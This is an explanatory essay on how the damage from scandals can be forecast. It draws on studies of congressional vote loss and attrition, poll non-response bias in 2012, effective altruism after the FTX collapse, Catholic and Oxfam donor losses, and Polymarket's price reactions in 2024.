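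Suppose half of all scandals are minor and reduce a member's vote share by 2 points, the other half are serious and reduce it by 12, and neither loss fades. If 100 scandals break just before an election and everyone stays on the ballot, the average loss is 7 points. If another 100 break early in the term and 40 of the 50 members with serious scandals leave before the election, 50 minor cases and 10 serious ones remain. Their average loss is (50 × 2 + 10 × 12) / 60, or about 3.7 points. The loss appears to have almost halved, but only because most of the members with serious scandals left.

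Pereira and Waterbury considered whether strategic retirement explained their pattern and concluded that it did not. No one can observe how many votes the departed members would have won, so any such test has to be indirect. Hirano and Snyder face the same problem because more than a third of the scandal-hit members in their period retired without seeking re-election. They warn that their estimates may be too low if those members would have done especially badly.

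Departures also affect the four-year figure. About a quarter of the members in the study by Praino and colleagues resigned or retired, and only about half survived the next election. The 12-point loss includes members who lost their seats, while the 5-point loss covers only those who won and ran again. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore occur because the weakest incumbents dropped out of the sample. The researchers did control for seniority, campaign spending, challenger strength and the district's politics.

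Four years is at best an average for how long a scandal reduces a politician's vote. Mark Sanford admitted to an affair in 2009, while he was governor of South Carolina, and won a House seat there four years later. Nate Silver, an election analyst, calculated that Sanford's margin was still about 13 points smaller than the district's party registration suggested.

A forecaster therefore needs to estimate on the first day both whether the politician will leave and how many votes he or she will lose by staying. Studies of vote loss measure only the second, and only among politicians who judged that they could survive. Forecasting a five-point loss for every accused member would greatly understate the damage to the quarter or third who never reach the ballot.

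### Whether polarisation protects politicians

Hamel and Miller's *How Voters Punish and Donors Protect Legislators Embroiled in Scandal* compares House members involved in about 100 scandals between 1980 and 2010 with similar members who had no scandal, matched on party, seniority, ideology and previous vote. Hamel told Grossmann that a scandal reduced a member's vote share by 4 points on average, or by 8 if the *New York Times* covered it in the first thirty days. Scandals without media coverage had no visible effect.

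The amount of emotional coverage did not predict a fall in *Fortune*'s ratings of companies, as the last section described. Voters may depend on the news more than executives do, since executives often know rival companies firsthand. But the *Times* also tends to cover the worst scandals, so publicity does not explain all of the difference between 4 and 8 points.

Hamel and Miller found no loss of votes from scandals after 1994. They chose that year because close competition for control of the House began then, after decades of Democratic control. When a single seat might decide which party runs the House, voters have more reason to overlook a scandal in their own party.

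Donors also began to respond differently after 1994, when members started raising more money after a scandal broke than before it. Over the whole period, the average increase was 35%, or about 60% when the press covered the scandal. Most of the money came from individuals, including many in other states who could not vote in the race but wanted to protect their party's seat. As with the Goya buycott, some of the support came from people outside the group whose loyalty was in question.

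The finding of no loss after 1994 is hard to reconcile with Basinger's figures, since most of the period he studied falls after that year. If about half of the 100 scandals came after 1994 and results varied as much as in his data, the margin of error would be nearly 3 points of vote share. A real loss of 2 points could then easily have gone undetected.

In *Do Scandals Matter?* (2023), political scientist Brandon Rottinghaus examined scandals involving presidents, governors and members of Congress from 1972 to 2021, and found that politicians generally survived them more often in the polarised era. However, White House officials in Trump's first term were no more likely to keep their jobs than officials in earlier periods.

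The figures in *Scandal* (Rottinghaus, 2025) show no steady decline in accountability. According to a review in Washington Monthly (2025), 47% of scandals led to resignations in the Watergate era, about 50% in the 1980s, about 40% under Bill Clinton, 43% in the Bush years and 45% in Trump's first term. The rate was lowest under Clinton, before the most polarised years.

The book covers 156 presidential scandals, or about 30 in each of the five periods if they were evenly spread. A rate calculated from 30 cases has a margin of error of about 18 points, so differences of this size between periods could be due to chance.

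Officials seem to take longer to leave office. Ryan Zinke, Trump's first secretary of the interior, stayed for 16 months despite a series of scandals over using government resources for private travel, and later won election to the House. A study would have counted him as a survivor if it checked after one year but not after two. His case also suggests why polarisation might protect elected politicians more than officials. Loyal voters can keep a congressman in his seat, but a cabinet secretary needs the president's support, and Zinke had lost the administration's support weeks before he left.

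The number of scandals among governors has fallen sharply since 2011. Rottinghaus attributes this to weaker oversight, because one party now controls the governorship and the legislature in 38 states and has little reason to investigate itself. Comparing survival rates across periods is therefore risky, since misconduct that would have caused a scandal in 1990 may never come out today.

Rottinghaus (2026) puts the case more strongly in *Voters shrug off scandals, paying a price in lost trust*, an article based on more than 800 scandals. He writes that scandals "hurt less, fade faster and rarely end political careers". But two of his examples, Andrew Cuomo and Jim McGreevey, point the other way. Both resigned as governors over sex scandals, and although they were later able to run for mayor, both lost.

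The article's second explanation for milder damage is the decline of local news. A typical House scandal used to produce 70 or more stories in the district's largest newspaper, and now produces about 23. If voters punish only the scandals they hear about, as Hamel and Miller's results suggest, this decline could reduce the damage even without stronger party loyalty. Local coverage shrank and party loyalty grew over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate.

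Politicians probably survive scandals somewhat more easily than they did in the 1970s, but the evidence that they leave office more slowly is stronger than the evidence that fewer of them leave. The base rates from Congress are still useful to forecasters, with some allowance for safer seats and stronger partisanship, because scandals still end some careers.

### The 68 game-changers of 2012

These studies measure outcomes but not what people expected. Media coverage of the 2012 presidential race between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney provides some evidence of those expectations. American media described 68 moments in the campaign as "game-changers", according to *The Gamble*, a book by the political scientists Sides and Vavreck. They concluded that "most game-changers do not really change the game that much", as quoted in a review by the United States Studies Centre.

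One of the 68 was a leaked video in which Romney dismissed close to half of Americans as dependent on the government. Sides and Vavreck worked with YouGov to interview a sample of 45,000 people repeatedly during the campaign. In the two weeks after the video, some of Romney's supporters left him, but they told the pollsters they were undecided, not that they would vote for Obama. According to UCLA, they returned after Romney did well in the first debate, and their return looked like a surge.

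In December 2011, before almost all of these events, Sides and Vavreck had also used expected economic growth to predict that Obama would win 52.9% of the vote. He won about 52%, so knowing about the 68 game-changers could have improved the forecast by less than a percentage point.

Individual events may still have affected the vote. Sides and Vavreck compare the campaign to a tug of war, in which the rope stays still because both teams are pulling hard. If ten events had each moved the vote by a point, five in each direction, the result would have been the same as if none had moved it. But a commentator who treats one event as decisive has overlooked what the other side will do next, as focalism would predict.

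The count of 68 is also weak evidence about what most observers believed. An event made the list if even one commentator called it a "game-changer", and nobody counted the commentators who thought it unimportant. People use the term more as a cliché than as a forecast, and some of the events, such as debates, were not scandals.

Some people judged the events well at the time. On 2 October 2012, about two weeks after the video came out, WFSU (2012) quoted Sides saying it was "far too early to say it's devastating". He made an exception for Todd Akin, a Republican Senate candidate in Missouri who had suggested that women's bodies can prevent pregnancy after "legitimate rape", and who went on to lose that November. Sides said that gaffes can matter when voters know little about the candidate, and matter even more when most people disagree with what he said.

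Hamel similarly argues that voters already know Trump so well that they learn little from an indictment. Many voters know almost nothing about their representative, however, so a scandal may be the first thing they learn. On the first day, a forecaster can ask how much the news adds to what voters already believed.

### Polls that dip when few people change their minds

Polls can make a shock look larger than it is. In mid-September 2012, a Pew Research Center poll showed Obama leading Romney 51% to 42%. After Obama's poor debate performance on 3 October, Pew showed them tied at 46%. Analysts concluded that Romney had taken voters from Obama.

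*The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016) reports how respondents in the same Pew polls recalled voting in 2008. In September, 47% recalled voting for Obama and 32% for his Republican opponent, John McCain. In October, the figures were 42% and 37%. The debate could not have changed how people had voted four years earlier. Either it changed their memories or, more probably, Pew had reached a more Republican group in October.

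The researchers used a panel, a survey that returns to the same people. They polled users of the Xbox games console every day and analysed answers from 83,283 people who had responded at least once before the debate. Most were young men, so the researchers weighted the answers to match the electorate. When they adjusted only for traits such as age, sex, race and education, as most pollsters do, Obama's support fell by 6 points in four days. When they also adjusted for party, ideology and vote in 2008, it fell by only 2 to 3 points.

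Most of the apparent swing occurred because Democrats had stopped answering the polls. Among people who answered both the week before and the week after the debate, the researchers estimated that 0.5% switched from Obama to Romney and 0.2% from Romney to Obama.

In an illustration with invented numbers, a pollster contacts 10,000 people about a candidate who has the support of half the electorate. Normally, one person in ten answers. After a scandal breaks, a fifth of the people in the candidate's own party who would have answered ignore the call, support among independents falls from 50% to 40%, and nobody else changes.

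| Group | Contacted | Answer before | Of whom support the candidate | Answer after | Of whom support the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's party | 4,000 | 400 | 380 | 320 | 304 |
| Other party | 4,000 | 400 | 20 | 400 | 20 |
| Independents | 2,000 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 920 | 404 (44%) |

The poll shows support falling 6 points, from 50% to 44%. Real support has fallen only 2 points, to 48%, because independents make up a fifth of the electorate and a tenth of them changed their minds. The other 4 points come from loyal supporters who didn't feel like answering the poll. The pollster can recover the true figure by weighting each group by its share of the electorate: 0.4 × 95% + 0.4 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 48%.

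When the discouraged supporters start answering again, the uncorrected poll will rise by 4 points, and observers will conclude that voters have forgiven the candidate. Most of the apparent loss and recovery of support would then come from changes in who answers the poll. In the model from the first section, non-response inflates S, the temporary part of the effect, and the half-life measured from the polls partly reflects how long supporters take to start answering again.

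A second panel supports this account. The research organisation RAND paid its 3,666 participants to answer every week, and about 80% did, compared with fewer than 10% in a typical Pew poll. RAND's figures moved much less than Pew's, in which Obama's share of the two-party vote dropped from 55% to 48%.

Debates differ from scandals, but the blogger Mark Palko had applied the same reasoning to Romney's bad September. On election day, before the results came in, he described a hypothetical case in which embarrassing news made Romney's supporters avoid pollsters but changed no votes. Good Authority, a political science site, later published his account alongside Gelman's results. Sides and Vavreck's undecided Republicans suggest that some supporters did waver, so the news may have made some supporters avoid pollsters and others doubt their choice.

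Weighting each new sample to a fixed number of Democrats can hide a real loss, because people sometimes change their party as well as their vote. The political scientist Corwin Smidt raised this objection, which Good Authority published with a reply. The Xbox study largely avoids the problem because it used the party that people had named when they joined. The researchers also agree that real swings are larger in less partisan contests than in the last weeks of a presidential race. In a primary, for instance, party loyalty gives voters no reason to stay with an accused candidate.

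Supporters who won't talk to a pollster might not vote either, in which case the dip would reflect a real loss of votes. Gelman and colleagues thought this unlikely in 2012 because the shortage of Democrats in their sample had ended by the third debate, and Democrats had made up between 37% and 39% of voters in every presidential election since 1984.

Goedert (2014) found in *Political Scandal and Bias in Survey Responses* that district polls from House elections between 2002 and 2012 understated support for candidates accused of personal or financial scandal. Supporters may have avoided pollsters or been too embarrassed to admit their choice. Either way, anyone who took the polls at face value would have overestimated the damage.

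Asking people directly whether a scandal has changed their minds can lead researchers to underestimate the damage. Barari et al. (2023) surveyed 5,011 Americans in June 2023, after Trump's indictment. When asked how the indictment had changed their support, Republicans gave answers implying that it had helped him. Barari et al. also asked people how likely they were to support Trump, and how likely they would have been had they not known about the indictment. Republicans' average answers were 64.1% and 65.7%, which implies a loss of 1.6 points.

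The researchers suspect that many people who are asked how their opinion has changed instead say how much they like the candidate. A Republican who has always supported Trump may say that the indictment made him more supportive, to show which side he is on. The second format reduces that problem, but it requires people to imagine what they would think without the news, and the experiments on focalism give some reason to doubt that they can do so accurately.

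## Membership and donations after scandals in movements, charities and churches

A voter has to choose between candidates, but a member of a movement can stop turning up, and a donor can cancel a direct debit without choosing another charity. No official count records these departures, so researchers rely on surveys of attitudes and, as a measure of behaviour, on figures for pledges, subscriptions and donations. After the collapse of FTX in 2022, the two kinds of evidence seemed to conflict.

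### A movement and its most famous donor

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement of people who try to find out how to do the most good with their money and careers. They work on problems such as global poverty, animal welfare, pandemics and the risks of artificial intelligence. Some "earn to give", which means making as much money as they can to donate it.

Sam Bankman-Fried was the best-known example. He worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences, newsletter and online forum, and later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted him of defrauding its customers.

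Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund had given away more than $190 million since February 2022, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022). People had expected it to supply as much as 40% of that year's effective altruism grants for longtermist causes, which aim to protect future generations. The movement lost a major funder and much of its reputation within a few days, so it is hard to tell which loss caused the changes that followed.

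### Predictions from the first weeks

Many people were speculating that Bankman-Fried would destroy the effective altruism movement, according to Raw Story's *Sam Bankman-Fried is not an effective altruist*. Those who published forecasts under their own names were mostly calmer. In Marginal Revolution's *Is the EA movement dead?* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen answered "No." He thought that talented young people had not joined for the money, and pointed out that the foundation Open Philanthropy had spent over $400 million in 2021 and could carry on. But he expected fewer future billionaires to join, and thought the next ones might prefer a different label.

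*Samo Burja* (peterhartree, 2022), published on 17 November, excerpts a more detailed forecast by the analyst Samo Burja. Burja expected the scandal to fade from public discussion within a few months. He wrote that even if all the jobs and grants FTX had paid for disappeared, the movement would be no worse off financially than in 2019. He thought the lasting damage would be to its moral authority among a small number of careful and influential observers. In *What Sam Bankman-Fried’s downfall means for effective altruism* (2022), published the same day, the campaigner Josh Morrison expected fewer people to call themselves effective altruists and fewer students to sign up.

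Members of the effective altruism movement also predicted how the crisis would affect it. Ryan Carey guessed in *Putting things in perspective* that the crisis had undone perhaps 10% of what the movement had created, or set it back a couple of years. He feared the name "effective altruism" might never recover, but thought most of the movement's value lay in its organisations and social network. *A long-termist perspective on EA’s current PR crisis* presents an imagined scene from the 2050s in which a grandparent tells the family how the movement survived and prospered.

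A few essays can't show what most members expected, and some of the writers wanted to reassure their readers. But several made predictions that could be checked later.

### Two readings of 2023

In June 2023, *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* concluded that the collapse had not, overall, changed people's feelings about effective altruism (EA) very much. Few outsiders connected the two. When interviewers asked university students what they thought effective altruism meant and where they had first heard of it, 13 of the 233 who had come across it (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. In a survey of the American public, about 1% of those who had heard of EA mentioned FTX.

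One reader objected that these questions would miss most of the damage. A student who discovered EA in 2021 and thought less of it after FTX's bankruptcy would have no reason to mention FTX when asked where he first heard of the movement. The reader suggested asking people what concerns, if any, they had about EA.

Members reacted more strongly. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 members who answered in December 2022. They rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being before the crisis, though some summaries put the fall at up to a full point. In the same survey, 31% said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, and 38% said they were less likely to associate publicly with EA.

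Members reacted less evenly than the average suggests. Of the 951 who gave a rating for both dates, 53% gave the same score twice, 43% gave a lower score for the period after the collapse, and 4% gave a higher one. Among those whose scores fell, the average drop was about one and a half points. Another reader noted that averages in such surveys rarely fall outside 7 to 9.5, since anyone who would answer 3 has probably left already. Within so narrow a range, a drop of half a point is noticeable.

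Figures on behaviour looked worse. They include new pledges to Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate a share of their income (usually 10%), and gifts through EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants.

| | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter subscribers | Up 289 a month, June 2020 to November 2022 | Down 153 a month, December 2022 to September 2023 |
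| New Giving What We Can pledges | 2022 rate | About 70% lower in 2023 |
| Monthly donors to EA Funds, compared with a year earlier | Up in every month on record | Down 10% in early 2023 and 20% by September |
| Rise in EA Funds donors from November to December | 36%, average of five years | 6% in 2022 |
| Monthly users of the EA Forum, compared with a year earlier | Up 143% in October 2022 | Unchanged in August 2023 |

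*Estimating EA growth rates* (2023) gives a more mixed picture. It combines data from 14 projects with projections made in August for the rest of the year. Measures of early interest, such as newsletter subscriptions and website visits, were on course to grow by 30% in 2023, after growing by 73% in 2022. Measures of deep involvement, such as conference attendance, were on course to grow by 8%, after growing by 61%. New Giving What We Can pledges were on course to fall by 44%, but total donations from smaller donors were on course to rise by 24%, after falling by 13% in 2022.

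Part of the disagreement is about arithmetic, because that estimate combined levels, such as the number of subscribers, with changes, such as the number of new pledges. The annual average of a level can rise while an organisation is shrinking. Suppose a group grows steadily from 100 members to 200 during 2022 and then shrinks steadily to 180 during 2023. Its average membership rises 27%, from 150 to 190, although it lost members throughout the second year. Since the collapse came in November, after months of rapid growth, annual averages would make 2023 look healthier than it was.

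Surveys reach only people who are still willing to answer, so they may miss the angriest members. Counts of pledges and subscribers reflect people who left or never joined, but they also change with budgets, advertising and the time of year.

### Reputation, money and effort

Giving What We Can usually asks people to pledge around the new year but seems not to have done so in January 2023, and new pledges that month were 80% below the previous January. The missing drive doesn't explain the rest of the year, because pledges were still down about 70% with January excluded. The comparison with 2022 is a bigger problem, because FTX was then at the height of its fame and the philosopher William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a widely publicised book about longtermism, that August. Pledges would probably have fallen somewhat in 2023 even without a scandal.

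The newsletter provides a fairer comparison because its earlier trend covers more than two years. It went from steady growth to steady loss within weeks of the bankruptcy, which is hard to explain by one good summer. Visits to the movement's introductory web page are weaker evidence. They reached their lowest level since 2017, but they had started to fall in February 2022, nine months before the collapse.

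Lost funding could explain a fall in recruitment, because FTX had paid for many of the people who did the recruiting. It doesn't explain as easily why fewer people gave their own money, although the slump in cryptocurrencies and fears of a recession may have contributed. The public figures gave only the net change, not separate counts of arrivals and departures. A rise in cancelled subscriptions would suggest disillusionment, whereas a fall in new ones could simply mean that nobody was paying for outreach.

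Besides the FTX scandal, members argued early in 2023 about an old offensive email by a prominent philosopher, sexual misconduct by a well-known figure in the movement, and the purchase of a country house for conferences. In a survey at the end of that year, 13% of the 304 members who gave reasons for being dissatisfied named FTX as a very important reason, fewer than named the choice of causes (22%) or the leadership (20%). FTX may have made them more willing to criticise the leaders for other things.

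The figures for 2024 are even weaker evidence about reputation. In its strategy for 2025 and 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism explained that it had chosen not to try to grow the movement in 2024 while it rebuilt its own organisation. It also cut its spending by 24%, mostly by spending less on events. Participation in many of its programmes fell only modestly. A forecaster who saw those falls without knowing about the decision could easily have attributed them to continuing damage from the scandal.

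### What members said later

Satisfaction reached its lowest recorded level more than a year after the bankruptcy. The figures for 2020 and late 2022 come from Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*.

| When members answered | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.26 |
| Late 2022, after the collapse | 6.95 |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | 6.77 |
| 2024 | 7.11 |

The low figure of 6.77 comes from a special survey of 398 people, which probably attracted a different mix of members than the larger regular surveys did. But members had also learned much more about the scandal by then, including allegations that some leaders had been warned about Bankman-Fried. A survey in the first month would have missed any damage from those later disclosures.

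Members also remembered their earlier satisfaction inaccurately. Those whom the researchers could match across surveys had rated it at 7.4 in late 2022, but a year later they remembered it as 6.9. They may have been thinking of a lower point in early 2023. Still, the gap is as large as the half-point fall reported in December 2022, which also relied on people's memory of how they had felt. The regular surveys, which don't depend on memory, show a fall of 0.3 points between 2020 and late 2022.

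By 2024 average satisfaction with the community was close to its old level. Some of that recovery may be due to turnover, because newer members are happier with the community than long-standing ones. People who joined before 2010 averaged 6.25, and people who joined in 2024 averaged 7.55. If a tenth of the whole membership were replaced, with people from the first group leaving and people from the second joining, the average would rise by 0.13 points without anybody changing their mind. The whole rise from late 2022 to 2024 was 0.16 points.

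Members' public behavior changed more than their satisfaction did. By the end of 2023, 31% had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects, and another 15% had temporarily stopped promoting EA. Only 2.5% said they had stopped donating to its projects. Many of those still involved evidently thought the name had become a liability, much as Carey and Cowen had expected.

### Growth in 2025 and an objection to it

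The Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) reported that the number of people taking part in its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025 at every level of involvement, above its targets of 7.5–10%. The broadest group, people who had taken at least one active step to explore effective altruism, grew from about 47,000 to 58,000. The Centre's spending rose by only 0.4% like for like.

The growth came mainly where the Centre made an effort. It increased the number of its introductory EA Summits from three to nine, and attendance rose from 409 to 1,095. On the EA Forum, where it had cut staff from about five to two, the number of logged-in users rose by 1%. This suggests that reputation was no longer the main limit on the movement's growth, at least among the people it was trying to reach. It also implies that part of the earlier decline came from a lack of effort. But the Centre was counting participants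 in its own programmes, and some of them may have been members previously active elsewhere.

Figures for 2026 are incomplete. The newsletter had almost 64,000 subscribers at the end of January, a record, and the Centre aimed for further growth of 10–15% over the year. In July, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell, which recommends charities that help people in poor countries. One foundation's decision is weak evidence of how the public sees EA, but it supports Cowen's argument that the movement had other sources of money.

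Some costs don't appear in the growth figures. The Centre wanted to expand its communications team from one person to seven in 2025 but ended the year with three. Among the several reasons it gave was that perceived damage to the EA brand made some candidates nervous.

A former employee of the Centre made a more basic objection in 2026, arguing that FTX had caused a problem of trust that better publicity could not solve. Leaders of the movement had supported and celebrated Bankman-Fried, so members had good reason to trust them less. The critic thought the movement should have concentrated on governance, openness and accountability, and that growth was a poor sign of recovery. The critic also believed that many experienced members had drifted away or now called themselves only "EA-adjacent".

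The survey from December 2022 supports the distinction between trust and brand. Because of the crisis, 58% of members had concerns about the movement's central organisations, but only 25% had concerns about its principles or philosophy. The most involved members worried more than others about the organisations and their leaders, and less about the principles. A year later, trust in the Centre and in Open Philanthropy had fallen further.

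The evidence that experienced members have drifted away is weaker, since it rests largely on the critic's own acquaintances. In the 2024 survey, 86% of members expected to still be involved in three years, with no clear difference between longer-standing and newer members. But people who had already drifted away would not have answered, so the survey can't show how many left. Participant totals could also hide the loss of experienced people, because a newcomer counts the same as an experienced member.

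### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast from late 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bankman-Fried will take the movement down with him | The movement survived, and participation in the Centre's programmes grew in 2025 |
| Burja: public discussion will fade within months | Google searches for "effective altruism" were back at their early 2022 level by March 2023 |
| Burja: careful observers will stop taking the movement's moral claims at face value | Nobody measured this group separately |
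| Morrison: fewer people will use the name and fewer students will join | 31% of members surveyed had stopped using the name by the end of 2023; enrolment in the introductory online course was heading for an 18% fall that year |
| Carey: a setback of a couple of years | Plausible, but it depends on the comparison |

The prediction of collapse was wrong, but it was mostly anonymous speculation. The signed forecasts were fairly accurate, especially those that specified what kind of damage to expect. The June 2023 report, which played down the effect, missed more than Morrison had in the first week.

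The size of the setback depends on the comparison. Carey measured it against a world in which FTX never existed, not one in which FTX stayed honest and solvent. The Centre's early data suggest that EA was larger in 2025 than in 2021, before FTX's money and fame sped up its growth, so the movement may have kept some of what it gained from Bankman-Fried. Compared with its growth rate in the summer of 2022, however, it lost several years of growth.

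By the summer of 2023, search interest in effective altruism had returned to its old level, but more of the people searching were looking for something bad about it. Eight of the 19 searches that Google listed as most closely related to "effective altruism" were clearly negative, including "effective altruism cult", compared with one of 19 in early 2022.

### Catholic parishes

The Catholic Church in the United States suffered losses that lasted much longer. Accusations of abuse against clergy came out in different places at different times, so in *Losing My Religion* (2015), Nicolas Bottan and Ricardo Perez-Truglia compared postal districts before and after a local scandal with districts that had no new scandal at that time. They measured religious participation and charitable giving. Event studies of share prices use the same method, with companies in place of neighbourhoods.

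Participation and charitable giving both fell after a local scandal and stayed lower for years. Bottan and Perez-Truglia estimate the lost donations at more than $2.3 billion a year nationwide, about ten times the direct costs of the scandals, such as lawsuits. A forecaster who counted only the settlements would have missed most of the damage.

People's religious beliefs did not change significantly. Catholics who stopped attending had apparently lost faith in the institution rather than in God, much as EA members doubted their organisations more than their principles.

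The local comparison may understate the total harm. Catholics everywhere could read the *Boston Globe*'s investigation, so participation probably fell in the comparison districts too, much as favourability did for United's rivals. The national dollar figure is less certain than the local results because it is scaled up from them.

In *Substitution and Stigma* (2013), Daniel Hungerman estimated that the Catholic Church lost about two million members because of the scandals. Some stopped belonging to any church and others joined Protestant ones. Baptist churches gained significantly, but the Episcopal Church, whose services are much closer to Catholic ones, did not.

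Many unhappy Catholics seem to have wanted something different from the church they were leaving, perhaps because a similar one reminded them of it. A forecaster going by the Bud Light boycott, in which drinkers switched to similar beers, might have expected them to choose the most similar church. The lack of a close substitute may not protect an organisation if people are rejecting the kind of thing it offers.

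Several features of the abuse scandals could explain why the losses lasted. The victims were children from Catholic families, so members had reason to fear for their own children. Church leaders had often known about accused priests and moved them to other parishes, so the abuse reflected on the whole institution. New accusations and lawsuits also kept appearing for decades. By contrast, FTX's collapse was a single event, and most of the people the company defrauded had no connection with effective altruism.

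### Oxfam's donors and its government money

In February 2018, *The Times* reported that Oxfam staff had paid for sex while working in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake, and that the charity had not been open about why they left. Mark Goldring, Oxfam's chief executive in Britain, told MPs that 7,000 people had cancelled their regular donations in the ten days after the story broke.

The figure of 7,000 lost donors is an early count with no baseline. A large charity loses some regular donors every week, so not all of the 7,000 left because of Haiti. The figure also leaves out people who would have started giving that month but decided against it.

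The cancellations were also a small part of the financial problem. If each of the 7,000 donors who cancelled had been giving £20 a month, Oxfam would have lost about £1.7 million a year, but in June 2018 it was planning cuts of £16 million. It had also agreed to stop bidding for British government funds until ministers were satisfied with its standards. The government lifted that restriction in March 2021, then imposed it again the following month after new allegations about staff in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

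The restriction outlasted the news coverage because it was a formal decision that remained until officials reversed it. A forecaster assessing a charity should therefore find out how much of its income comes from a few institutions, and what those institutions would require before they paid again.

### Why insiders and outsiders react differently

Many outsiders never hear the news, or don't connect it with the organisation. Among the few Americans who knew about both EA and FTX, attitudes towards EA were about 1.5 standard deviations lower, a very large difference, although the estimate is uncertain. If these people make up 1% of those who have heard of EA, the group's average attitude falls by only 0.015 standard deviations, too little for an ordinary survey to detect. The same poll can therefore be consistent with severe damage among people who follow the movement closely and none among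 the public at large.

The two groups also learned different things from the news. Members had relied on the movement's leaders to choose causes, distribute money and judge people, so Bankman-Fried's fraud gave them a reason to doubt the leaders' judgement. People who had never relied on those leaders learned only that a rich man had been dishonest. Investors seem to make a similar distinction when they mark down a company more for harming its own customers than for harming strangers.

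Many insiders stay and complain after a scandal because friends, jobs and habits tie them to the organisation. People thinking of joining have no such ties and can drop the idea without telling anyone. This may explain why few EA members stopped donating while new pledges fell sharply.

An organisation can start to shrink after a scandal even if no members leave in protest. Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, and in an ordinary year 1,000 leave and 1,500 join, so it grows by 500. If a scandal cuts the number of new members by 70%, only 450 join while 1,000 still leave, and the movement shrinks by 550. A survey of existing members would not reveal the problem, so a forecaster needs to estimate the number of people leaving and the drop in new members separately.

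Insiders may also misjudge what outsiders think. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* mentions claims that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX, and suggests that EA members in policy overestimate how much others care about the movement's troubles. This fits the experiments in which people who had blundered expected harsher judgements than they received. Some members who stopped using the name may have been hiding an association that few people would have held against them.

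They may still have been right to be careful. A member looking for a job in government or technology has to worry about what a few well-informed employers think, not the average American, and the surveys reached too few such people to measure their views. Burja's forecast was about the same small group, so three years of public polls and participation figures haven't tested it.

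## How well markets and forecasters have judged sudden news

Only a few people published forecasts after FTX collapsed, and they lost nothing if they were wrong. On a prediction market, thousands of people stake money on whether an event will happen. Prices record their forecast continuously, including in the minutes after bad news, so anyone can later compare it with the outcome.

### Reading a price as a probability

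A typical prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. At 60 cents, buying makes money on average only if the event's probability is above 60%, so people who think it is higher buy and those who think it is lower sell. The price settles where buying and selling balance, which is why traders read 60 cents as a 60% chance.

Fees, limited budgets and bettors' fondness for long odds can pull a contract's price away from the true probability. Researchers check for this by grouping contracts with the same price and counting how often the events happened. Gauriot and Page did this for 7,703 football matches on the betting exchange Betfair in *How Market Prices React to Information* (2020). Prices were so close to the actual frequencies that even at 81 cents, the most mispriced level, buyers would have earned only about 1%.

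As with shares, prices that recover, on average, after bad news suggest that traders overreacted, and prices that keep falling suggest that they underreacted. When scandals cut candidates' prices from 60 cents to 40, traders overreacted if half of those candidates go on to win, and underreacted if only 30% do.

A price can recover in most cases even if nobody overreacted. Suppose a newspaper accuses a minister, and there is a 30% chance that further evidence will force her out within two weeks. A contract that pays $1 if she stays through those two weeks should fall from nearly $1 to 70 cents. In seven cases out of ten, nothing more comes out and the price returns to $1. In the other three, it drops to zero. Someone who looked only at the seven cases where she stayed would conclude that traders had overreacted, even though 70 cents was the right price.

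### Three shocks in the summer of 2024

Tsang and Yang (2026), in *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets*, analysed 3.65 million trades in Polymarket's 2024 American presidential election market. They tracked the price of a bet on Trump winning for four hours after each of three events.

| Event | Price just before, in cents | Furthest point | After four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
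| Biden–Trump debate, 27 June | 61.0 | 72.1 | 63.0 |
| Attempt on Trump's life, 13 July | 60.0 | 70.9 | 70.9 |
| Biden's withdrawal, 21 July | 66.0 | 62.0 | 64.0 |

The debate and the assassination attempt each raised Trump's price by about 11 cents. Four-fifths of the rise after the debate disappeared within four hours, while the rise after the attempt remained.

A rush of buyers can push a price up for a while if few people are ready to sell, but the price falls back when more sellers arrive. Tsang and Yang estimated how much of each trading burst's effect on the price was temporary. The temporary part was relatively large after the debate and much smaller than the lasting part after the assassination attempt. When Biden withdrew, traders disagreed about whether this helped Trump. They bought and sold in similar amounts, so very heavy trading moved the price only a little.

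Four hours is a short time over which to test whether an effect lasts. Eight days after the assassination attempt, just before Biden withdrew, Trump's price had fallen to 66 cents, losing almost half of its rise. Other developments had moved the price in the meantime, including growing expectations that the Democrats would replace Biden.

### A small effect on Trump and a decisive one on Biden

Trump's price changed little on the night of the debate, but the price of a Biden victory fell sharply. The price of a victory for Kamala Harris, Biden's vice president, began to rise well before he withdrew. The debate led to the end of Biden's candidacy in less than four weeks, so Trump's price alone understated the debate's effect.

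Trump's price combined his chances against different opponents:

P(Trump wins) = P(Biden runs) × P(Trump beats Biden) + P(another Democrat runs) × P(Trump beats that Democrat)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before the debate Biden is certain to run and Trump has a 61% chance of beating him. Afterwards, Biden has a 50% chance of staying in the race, and Trump would have a 72% chance against him and a 54% chance against a replacement. Trump's overall chance is then 0.5 × 72% + 0.5 × 54%, or 63%, which is only 2 points higher even though the debate was a disaster for Biden. Temporary buying may explain most of what happened to the real price that night, but the calculation shows why the price of one outcome can stay stable while the chance of another changes greatly.

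An organisation may recover from a scandal because it gets rid of the person responsible. A forecaster asked whether a scandal will "blow over" should therefore give separate probabilities for the chief executive keeping his job and for the company keeping its customers.

### Goals as sudden news

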